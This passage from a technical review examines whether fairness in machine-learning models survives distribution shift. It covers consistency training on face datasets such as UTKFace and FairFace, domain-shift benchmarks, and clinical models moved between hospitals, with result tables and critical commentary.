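- c is the expansion factor, which must be above 3 and is capped at 1 divided by the teacher's highest error rate.

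Suppose the teacher's error rates range from 10% to 12%, c is 8 and R is 1%. The new model's gap is then at most 2/7 × (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.08), or about 0.057. This is looser than the 0.02 limit on the teacher's own gap. The theorem is more useful for accuracy, since a companion formula limits the new model's error to about 5.4%, roughly half the teacher's.

The theorem limits the gap on an even mixture of source and target images, where opposite gaps in the two domains can cancel out. The target gap can therefore be as large as twice that limit plus the source gap, or about 0.13 when the source gap is 0.02.

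### Balancing consistency across cells

No suitable teacher exists at the start, because a model trained on the source is accurate and fair only there. An and colleagues therefore use the model from the end of each epoch as the teacher for the next. Training adds together three losses:

1. The ordinary prediction loss on labelled source images.
2. An adversarial loss that matches the groups' embeddings within the source. One version is Madras and colleagues' method, called Laftr. The other, CFair, uses a separate adversary for each true label.
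3. A consistency loss on images from both collections. The teacher predicts the label of a lightly altered image. If it is confident enough, the current model must make the same prediction for a heavily altered copy.

The third loss comes from FixMatch, an earlier method for training on unlabelled images. An and colleagues modify it by sorting the images into four cells according to each person's true group and predicted label, averaging the loss within each cell, and giving more weight to cells where the teacher makes fewer confident predictions. If three cells have 900 confident predictions each and the fourth has 300, the fourth receives half of the total weight. But if the teacher confidently mistakes a woman for a man, her photograph goes into the wrong cell and training reinforces the mistake.

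An and colleagues' consistency training resembles the second stage of FATDM, which gives an image and its translation similar embeddings. The main difference is that FATDM learns its translations from several training domains, whereas An and colleagues choose the alterations by hand.

### Coloured shapes

The first experiments used computer-generated images of cubes and cylinders. The model predicted the shape. Colour (red or yellow) defined the groups, and size was the nuisance factor.

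One subpopulation shift changed the proportions of the sizes. Another reversed the relation between colour and shape, so the share of cubes among red objects moved between 20% and 80%. Laftr, trained only on the source, stayed accurate and fair under both. It did poorly under a domain shift in which the source contained only the two smallest of eight sizes, and adding adversarial matching between the domains did not help. FixMatch restored accuracy but could leave the groups unequal, which balancing the cells corrected.

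The test strongly favours consistency training, because that method altered images by cropping and padding them, which changes an object's apparent size. The developer had in effect built the shift into the training, while the matching method had to infer it from the data.

### From UTKFace to FairFace

In the main test on real images, a network predicted gender from photographs of faces, with race as the group. The source was UTKFace and the target was FairFace, a collection drawn from Flickr, Twitter, newspapers and other websites. The two differ in camera angle and facial expression, among other things. An and colleagues ran the test in two settings:

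- Setting 1 compared white and Black people, with 8,565 labelled source images and 24,552 unlabelled target images.
- Setting 2 compared white people with everyone else, with 5,000 labelled source images and 52,865 unlabelled target images.

The table gives results on the target, averaged over five runs. Accuracy is in percent, and the equalized odds gap, averaged over the two labels, is in percentage points. "Domain matching" adversarially matches all source and target embeddings. "Unevenness" is the published variance of accuracy across the four cells.

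| Method | Accuracy, setting 1 | Gap | Unevenness | Accuracy, setting 2 | Gap | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.5 | 9.9 | 5.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Laftr | 74.4 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 73.3 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| CFair | 73.5 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 73.8 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Laftr + domain matching | 74.3 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 74.4 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| CFair + domain matching | 74.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 74.5 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
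| Laftr + FixMatch | 83.9 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 83.8 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| CFair + FixMatch | 83.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 83.6 | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Laftr + balanced consistency | 85.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 84.7 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| CFair + balanced consistency | 84.5 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 84.7 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

Consistency training is about 10 points more accurate in both settings, but its results for the gap between races are much weaker. In setting 1, CFair with domain matching had a gap of 5.3, slightly smaller than either version of the new method. In setting 2, the new method's gaps of 7.0 and 7.3 were larger than the ordinary network's 6.1, although An and colleagues write that it outperforms all the baselines there.

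The new method has by far the lowest unevenness, but this figure also counts differences between the two labels. A model that recognises men better than women scores badly on it even if it treats the races alike. In setting 2, balancing reduced Laftr's unevenness from 11.6 to 2.9 while the gap between races rose slightly, so most of the improvement must have come from evening out accuracy between men and women. The units are also unclear, because a gap of 5.7 points implies a variance of at least 8.1 squared points, yet the table gives 2.8. The unevenness figures are therefore only useful for comparing methods.

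### Why domain matching did worse

The matching baselines used group membership only within the source data, where Laftr and CFair compare racial groups. The baselines matched the two collections as whole populations, without regard to group or label.

Changes in base rates explain little of the poor accuracy in setting 1. The share of men fell from 56% in the source training data to 53% in the target among white people, and from 51% to 47% among Black people. The shift was larger in setting 2, where the share rose from 45% to 59% among white people and from 38% to 50% among everyone else. Domain matching reduced the gap for Laftr and CFair in setting 1 but increased it in setting 2. This fits the argument that matching whole populations does harm when base rates change. However, the groups and the amount of data also differed between the settings, and most standard deviations were between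 1 and 2 points.

Much of the accuracy advantage comes from altering the images, which the new method could do without target data. In setting 1, Laftr alone reached 74.4% accuracy on the target, and the full method reached 85.5%. When An and colleagues applied the consistency loss only to source images, the Laftr version still reached 82.4%, so about 8 of the 11 points came without using the target images. When they limited the alterations to cropping and flipping, accuracy fell to 77.3%, only 3 points above domain matching. A fairer comparison would have trained the matching baselines on the same heavily altered images.

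A separate test of individual alterations complicates this explanation. A run that nominally left the images unchanged reached 81.6%, well above the result for cropping and flipping, and the paper does not explain why.

The balancing had a clearer effect on the gap, which rose from 5.7 to 7.7 points when the four cells had equal weights instead of weights adjusted during training.

The comparison did not include cell-wise alignment. An and colleagues correctly say that this is hard to achieve without target labels, but their own method sorts target images into cells by predicted label, and they could have matched embeddings within those cells. About a quarter of the predicted labels would have been wrong early in training, but their method starts with the same problem. Their tables also give no figures for MMD, so the claim about it is hard to assess.

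For every method that trained on target images, the researchers also used target labels to choose the final model, comparing accuracy and gap on labelled target images. Domain matching and consistency training had the same help, but a developer without target labels could not choose a model this way.

Alterations must also leave the group unchanged. An and colleagues excluded three that change colour or contrast because they might change a person's apparent race, and these three produced the largest gaps when tested individually. Census records have no equivalent of tilting a photograph, so An and colleagues made small changes to age, education and working hours, assuming that a person's income bracket would stay the same. With California as the source, the method left a smaller gap than Laftr in most other states, but they acknowledge that weak alterations limited its performance on such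 data.

Matching can also help with images when the method treats the groups themselves as the domains. In *Fairness Meets Cross-Domain Learning*, Iurada and colleagues use domain-matching techniques to reduce visual differences between photographs of men and women, and report that this makes a hair-colour classifier less unequal between the two groups. Because this approach matches the groups to each other, it does not address a change of image collection.

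### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

UTKFace and FairFace both contain photographs. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced 100,000 faces in four visual styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The images come from existing datasets and web searches. At least three people labelled each image for gender, race, age and details such as glasses and beards, and the majority decided each label. The paper gives the number of labels per image as 39 in some places and 42 in others.

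Lin and colleagues trained six methods on three styles and tested them on the fourth, using no data from it in training. They repeated this for every style and averaged the results. The methods predicted whether a person was elderly, and the groups were either men and women or Black people and everyone else. Lin and colleagues call An and colleagues' method FCR. EIIL divides the training data into artificial environments and looks for a predictor that works in all of them, and FVAE separates group information from the rest of the embedding. The equalized odds gap here is summed over the two labels, so it is on twice the scale of An and colleagues' figures.

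| Method | Accuracy, gender groups | Gap | Accuracy, race groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCR | 78.9% | 0.143 | 72.3% | 0.169 |
| EIIL | 76.1% | 0.152 | 69.1% | 0.153 |
| FVAE | 74.6% | 0.154 | 72.8% | 0.177 |
| FATDM | 81.4% | 0.152 | 73.3% | 0.145 |
| FLAIR | 82.3% | 0.148 | 74.2% | 0.151 |
| FEDORA | 82.2% | 0.132 | 74.5% | 0.146 |

These results do not confirm the advantage of consistency training. FATDM, which aligns cells, was more accurate than FCR with both gender and race groups. Its gap was smaller between races but slightly larger between men and women. FEDORA did better than FCR on every measure. Lin and colleagues also used UTKFace and FairFace as the two domains, training on one and testing on the other. With gender groups, FATDM was again more accurate than FCR (89.1% compared with 84.2%) but had a slightly larger gap (0.125 compared with 0.119). With race groups, FCR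 was the most accurate of the six methods (79.1%, compared with 78.3% for FATDM), but its gap was larger than FATDM's (0.142 compared with 0.133).

The setting puts FCR at a disadvantage, since An and colleagues designed it for developers who have unlabelled target images. Its alterations, such as tilting or brightening, also do not turn a photograph into a sketch, so chains of neighbours are unlikely to connect the styles. FATDM, FLAIR and FEDORA can learn from the three training domains how styles differ. The experimenters used the original code but describe FCR as "distributionally robust regularization", which is not how An and colleagues' method works, so there is some doubt about what they ran.

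All six methods in the table are less accurate than a model that labels no face elderly, which would be about 88% accurate and have no gap. That estimate comes from a separate test without fairness terms, in which one model reached 88.2% accuracy while finding almost none of the elderly faces, so at most about 12% of the faces were elderly. The differences between the six methods' gaps are also small, and the paper gives no spread for individual methods.

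That separate test included MMD matching of the training styles, again without regard to group or label. For age, MMD had the highest F1 score of six methods, 46.3 compared with 25.7 for ordinary training. For gender, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 79.0% for ordinary training. Two methods that do not match distributions also fell to 51–56%, and all three did about as badly on FairFace. Poor tuning may explain a failure this widespread, since *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) notes that methods for reducing bias often need extensive tuning. Lin and colleagues did not report gaps between groups in this test, so it does not show whether MMD transfers fairness.

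### Large pretrained encoders

An and colleagues trained their networks on a few thousand labelled faces. Developers now often start with an encoder that others have trained on a very large image collection. Two papers from 2026 test ways of reducing disparity in such encoders, but neither compares these methods with matching embeddings between image collections.

*FairSplit* (2026) divides the embedding space and predicts from a part meant to be fair. Retraining a large image encoder on FairFace with this method reduced the demographic parity gap between men and women from 23.0 to 9.5 percentage points. The model kept 97% of the ordinary model's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones. *FairSplit* also left three pretrained encoders unchanged and learned a fair space on top of each for one facial attribute. A new classifier then used that space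 to predict a related attribute without group labels, and every disparity measure improved on all three encoders. This second experiment tests transfer to a new label, as in Madras and colleagues' Heritage Health experiment, and does not involve a change in the images.

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) changes the images. CLIP is a pretrained model that places pictures and captions in the same embedding space, so a user can search for pictures with words. The paper measures skew, which is how far the shares of age groups in the search results depart from the expected shares. Its method reduced skew from 0.421 to 0.151 on the face dataset it was developed with, but only from 0.657 to 0.641 on a second face dataset and from 0.744 to 0.742 on FACET, which is less similar to the original. A competing method that changes the text prompts raised skew to 0.578 on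 the original dataset but lowered it to 0.635 on FACET, the best result there. A developer who compared the two only on the original dataset would have chosen the one that barely helped on FACET.

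## Medical models moved between hospitals

Hospitals differ in more ways than most image collections do. Their patients, diseases, equipment and rules for labeling cases all vary, so moving a model from one hospital to another changes all of these at once. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) examined two clinical models whose gaps between groups changed after a move, and tried to identify which parts of the data had changed.

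### Two clinical models before and after a move

One model identifies skin conditions from one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. It chooses among 26 common conditions, plus a category for everything else. It was trained on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. It was tested on 1,843 cases from a similar service in Colombia and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Accuracy here means top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right condition is among the model's three best guesses.

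The other model predicts whether a patient in intensive care will stay for more than three days, using records from the first 24 hours. It was moved between wards of a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The source was the general intensive care units, with 17,641 patients, and the target was the cardiac units, with 10,442.

The gaps below are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served groups. They are averages over ten training runs.

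| Model and move | Overall accuracy | Gap between age groups | Gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: US → Colombia | 88.5% → 79.4% | 1.1 → 12.9 | 1.2 → 0.8 |
| Skin: US → Australia and New Zealand | 88.5% → 70.9% | 1.1 → 21.3 | 1.2 → 2.3 |
| Intensive care: general → cardiac units | 78.6% → 79.7% | 7.4 → 7.0 | 1.4 → 2.7 |

The skin model's performance differed little between age groups in the US but greatly elsewhere, while the gap between the sexes stayed small. An accuracy gap can grow because older patients at the new site have conditions that are harder to recognise, but that does not fully explain the wider age gap here. Among patients with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, the age gap was 4.0 points in the US and 31.8 in Australia and New Zealand, although some age groups had few patients with the condition.

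The evidence from intensive care is weaker. The demographic parity gap rose from 0.002 to 0.016 between the sexes and from 0.050 to 0.066 between age groups. The main text lists equalized odds as a property that failed to transfer, but the appendix reports no significant change in the equalized odds gap for either age or sex.

### When each gap stays the same

Schrouff and colleagues give a condition under which a fixed model keeps each property after a move:

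- The error rate among people with given inputs stays the same if, given the inputs, the true label is independent of the site.
- The demographic parity gap stays the same if, given the group, the inputs are independent of the site.
- The equalized odds gap stays the same if, given the group and the true label, the inputs are independent of the site.

The condition for equalized odds requires inputs to have the same distribution at both hospitals within each combination of group and label, such as women with a disease. Any fixed model then makes positive predictions at the same rate at both hospitals within each combination, so the gap can't change. Even when the condition for error rates holds, the overall error rate can rise if difficult cases become more common.

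When a classifier receives only an embedding, the inputs may differ between hospitals as long as the embeddings in each cell have the same distribution. Cell-wise alignment tries to meet this condition by training the encoder to discard whatever differs between hospitals within a cell. Pham and colleagues' exact-transfer result has the same condition.

Whether the raw inputs already meet these conditions depends on what changed. It helps to separate the disease a patient has from the label in the records, as Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) do in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. The next table applies the conditions to a model that diagnoses a disease from an image alone, in cases where only one thing changes.

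| What changes between hospitals | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's share of the patients | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Disease rates within groups | Can change | Stays the same |
| Imaging equipment | Can change | Can change |
| Labelling rules | Stays the same | Can change |

A change in disease rates, the base-rate shift described earlier, leaves a fixed model's error rates within each cell unchanged, but a change in labelling rules can alter them. If the hospital starts to label only severe cases as positive, the model flags the same patients as before, but those with positive labels are now sicker on average. Schrouff and colleagues represent both changes by the same arrow in their causal diagrams, from the site to the label.

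The first row of the table also needs care. If the groups are men and women, and the women at the new hospital are older, the images of women with the disease may change too, and then conditioning on sex alone is not enough.

### Testing what changed

To find out which variables a move affects directly, Schrouff and colleagues start with a diagram of causes. In the skin task, age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and all three affect the photographs. They then test each variable in turn:

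1. Train a classifier to tell the two sites apart using only the variable's causes.
2. Use its predictions to weight the patients, so that the causes have the same distribution at both sites.
3. Compare the variable's weighted averages at the two sites, repeating the comparison on resampled data.

Photographs have too many pixels to test directly for differences between datasets, so the researchers compared the outputs of a model trained to predict the condition from a photograph. As a check, they compared US data with other US data, where nothing should differ. The tests wrongly found a difference 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

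The Colombian patients were older than the US patients, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. After weighting for age and sex, 3 of the 27 categories of skin condition differed in frequency, and the photographs differed too. For instance, older women with seborrheic keratosis had a median of three photographs per case in the US and five in Colombia, although the Colombian figure is based on 18 cases. In Australia and New Zealand, the median age was 58, and 25 of the 27 categories differed in frequency. Doctors there had also confirmed some diagnoses by biopsy, so the labels were not equivalent, which the tests cannot detect.

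In intensive care, the site affected patients' age and sex, 5 of the 30 recorded types of previous illness, and treatments. The tests found no direct effect on laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. But age, sex, previous illness and treatment identified the type of unit 87% of the time, so the two sites had few comparable patients and the tests could easily have missed a difference. The reason for admission, which the model did not include, probably influenced all of these variables.

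The tests compare only averages, so they can also miss a change in spread. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using them to find likely problems, not to certify that a variable is stable.

### Aligning cells under a compound shift

Schrouff and colleagues call a shift compound when the site affects several variables. Alignment is most promising when only the equipment changes. If one hospital's images are darker, the encoder can learn to ignore brightness and lose little of medical value. But when labelling rules change, matching the cells can remove information about the disease from the representation.

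Suppose patients are healthy, mildly ill or severely ill, and each kind of patient produces the same images at both hospitals. Hospital 1 labels mild and severe cases positive, while hospital 2 labels only severe cases positive. Mild cases are in the positive cell only at hospital 1, so matching that cell exactly across hospitals requires mild and severe cases to have the same distribution of embeddings. Mild cases are in the negative cell only at hospital 2, so matching that cell exactly also requires them to have the same distribution as healthy people. Together, these requirements make all three kinds of patient indistinguishable to the model, which reduces the equalized odds gap to zero but leaves the model unable to diagnose anyone.

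If the equipment changes as well, the encoder can distinguish the hospitals and avoid this collapse, but the result may be worse for patients. Suppose hospital 2 applies the stricter rule only to women. The encoder can place that hospital's mildly ill women with the healthy and its mildly ill men with the sick. Every cell then matches, and the classifier can reproduce the recorded labels perfectly at both hospitals, with an equalized odds gap of zero. But at hospital 2 it misses every mildly ill woman while detecting every mildly ill man. Alignment can't correct this bias because the cells are defined by the biased labels.

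A shortage of data is another obstacle. Splitting patients by four age groups, two sexes and 27 categories of skin condition gives 216 cells. The Colombian data contain 1,299 adults, an average of about six per cell, which is far too few to match distributions of images. Schrouff and colleagues also warn that matching every combination of group and site quickly becomes impractical, especially within the small batches used to train networks.

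### Which remedies apply

Schrouff and colleagues judged Schumann and colleagues' method by its causal assumptions, without training an aligned encoder. They concluded that it suits a diagnostic task in which only the inputs change and the developer has some labelled target data. This conclusion covers fewer cases than Schumann and colleagues' bound, which holds whatever the cause of the shift. But the bound does not guarantee that training can make the cell distances small without destroying useful information, and under a compound shift this may not be possible.

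They assessed other remedies in the same way. Correcting disparity on the source alone comes with a guarantee mainly when only the patients' demographics change. Reweighting can handle a change in disease rates if nothing else changes. A developer can also restrict the model to inputs that meet the conditions above, but there may be none left after a compound shift. Fine-tuning on a few labelled cases from each new site may partly help, but it comes with no guarantee and produces a separate model for each site.

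In the intensive care task, adjusting the model's predictions to equalize odds between age groups in the general units cut the equalized odds gap there almost to zero and the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment made the model less fair, raising the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 11.4. The age pattern differed between the units, so the adjustment probably compensated for differences that the cardiac patients did not have. Adjusting for demographic parity instead left a gap of 0.078 in the cardiac units, compared with 0.066 before, a difference well within the spread between runs.

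For the skin task, they added the Australian and New Zealand cases to the US training data and tested again on the Colombian data. The age gap in top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's best guess, was 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 for the model trained on US data alone. This fits Pham and colleagues' finding that an extra source domain does not always help.

Their remaining suggestions, which do not involve the algorithm, are to collect data early from the hospitals that will use the model, choose a task where errors do less harm, run the model silently alongside doctors before it influences care, and keep monitoring each group afterwards.

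### Removing group information from medical images

Larger medical studies have mostly tested between-group matching, not matching between hospitals, so they bear only indirectly on aligning source and target.

Jones and colleagues prove that hiding the group cannot improve accuracy when the training and test data have the same distribution. They divide an image into features that reflect the disease and features that reflect the group. With unlimited data, ordinary training uses the group features only if they help predict the label in the training data, so removing them makes a difference only in that case. Removing them leaves accuracy intact only if they are uninformative in the test data. The two conditions cannot both hold when the distributions are the same, but they can at a new hospital, for example if older patients had the disease more often at the first hospital but not at the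 second.

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) reported results consistent with this in *MEDFAIR*. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets and compared ordinary training with ten other methods. Three of these were adversarial, including Madras and colleagues' LAFTR. None of the ten was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-served group or the gap between groups.

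Researchers also trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, moving between chest X-rays from Stanford and Boston, and between brain scans from weaker and stronger magnets. Some methods that ranked above ordinary training on the original data ranked below it on the new data. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training and ignores groups, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUROC in both settings.

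A lack of significance is weak evidence here because the test requires large differences. With 11 methods and ten comparisons, two methods' average ranks must differ by almost five places to count as significant. The choice of final model had a clearer effect. Selecting the version of an ordinary network that had the best AUROC for its worst-served group significantly improved that group's results, without significantly reducing overall AUROC.

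Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, paid much more attention to outside hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, six training methods and groups defined by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. They then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The collections differed in several ways at once, including how common each condition was. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 20% of the Boston images, 39% of those from California and 6% of those from Spain.

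They measured the gap between groups in the rate of missed disease. On the Boston data, several methods reduced this gap with little loss of AUROC. Accuracy transferred to other hospitals much more reliably than fairness did, and a small gap in Boston often did not mean a small gap elsewhere. They calculated the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and group. It was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for detecting collapsed lungs with patients grouped by sex and race combined, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair outside it. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and another three were below 0.5.

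The gap at a new hospital can be split into the original gap and each group's own change, using the same arithmetic as the triangle inequality at the start of the theory. When one model moved from California to Boston, the share of sick patients it wrongly labeled healthy rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 among men, and the gap between them went from −0.1 to 3.2 points. Across the tests, these unequal changes accounted for a substantial part of the gap at the new hospitals.

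Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model without data from the new hospital. For each method, they selected the model with the smallest gap in Boston among those with nearly the best AUROC, then compared its gap on outside data with the smallest gap any of their models achieved on that data. DANN, which is domain-adversarial training with patient groups in place of domains, came closest to that smallest gap on average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and group. Choosing the model whose embedding contained the least information about the group also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest Boston gap.

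These averages favour removing group information, but the published p-values greatly overstate the evidence. The p-value for DANN against ordinary training is about 10⁻¹¹⁷, but a rank test on 42 results per method cannot give a value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the calculation must have counted resampled copies of the results as new observations. The 42 results are also not independent, because they share models and patients. The researchers set decision thresholds separately for each dataset to maximise F1. If they did this for the outside datasets too, a hospital would need its own labelled cases to do the same.

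The two studies can both be right. Zong and colleagues mainly compared AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, while Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold. A method can make two groups' error rates more similar by shifting their scores, without ranking patients within either group any better.

### Matching two kinds of eye image

In *FairDomain*, Tian, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested methods that adapt a model to a new domain and reported the results by group. Their data cover 10,000 patients at one eye hospital, each with a retinal image from a specialist scanner and another from a scanning laser camera. They trained a model to detect glaucoma in the specialist-scanner images and tested it on the laser images. Alignment should work best in this situation, because the patients, and therefore their demographics, diseases and labels, stay the same and only the equipment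 changes.

The next table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest AUROC. CGDM trains the encoder so that images from the two domains would change the classifier in similar ways. CDTrans pairs similar images across domains and brings their features together. Fair identity attention, which the paper introduces, weights image features according to the patient's group. IRM trains a predictor to work in every training environment and uses no laser images.

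| Method and test images | Overall AUROC | Gap, race | Gap, ethnicity | Gap, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, specialist images | 0.803 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.010 |
| Ordinary model, laser images | 0.537 | 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| CGDM, laser images | 0.618 | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| CDTrans, laser images | 0.633 | 0.044 | 0.056 | 0.003 |
| CDTrans with fair identity attention, laser images | 0.635–0.636 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
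| IRM, laser images | 0.672 | 0.009 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

For glaucoma, all three gaps shrank under the shift, although Tian and colleagues write that disparities grew considerably. The ordinary model performed close to chance on the laser images, which probably explains its small gaps there.

CGDM and CDTrans recovered some of the lost accuracy for every group, but neither made the groups more equal than the unadapted model did. Fair identity attention barely raised CDTrans's overall AUROC and reduced only the ethnicity gap, by 0.007. About 80 of the 2,000 test patients were Hispanic, so the ethnicity gaps are especially uncertain. CGDM and CDTrans do not match the domains separately within each group, so their results provide little evidence about cell-wise alignment. They do show that alignment without regard to group can leave gaps in place even when the patients and labels are the same.

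### Pretrained medical encoders

Developers increasingly start from encoders that others trained on very large collections of medical images. Recent studies find group disparities in these models too, but those below do not test whether aligning representations across hospitals reduces the disparities.

Disparities appear most consistently between age groups. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested encoders that link images with text and found gaps between age groups on the Boston data. The gaps for sex and race were smaller, though results for Asian patients were often much better or much worse than average, which may reflect their small number. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compared encoders trained on 904,170 retinal photographs from either a London eye hospital or a diabetes programme in Shanghai. Both performed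 competitively on data very different from their training data. Gaps between age groups remained, while sex and ethnicity made little difference.

*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) measures gaps between groups under different ways of fitting a pretrained encoder to a diagnostic task. It balances disease rates across groups so that they don't distort the comparison. All its patients come from the Boston collection, so it doesn't test how the gaps change when a model moves to another hospital.

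*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests models on outside data but doesn't measure gaps between groups. The models generally still found most of the disease but raised many more false alarms, while their AUROC fell much less. This suggests that the old decision thresholds no longer suited the new scores. If scores shift more for one group than for another, a fixed threshold will produce unequal error rates even if each group's AUROC has barely changed.
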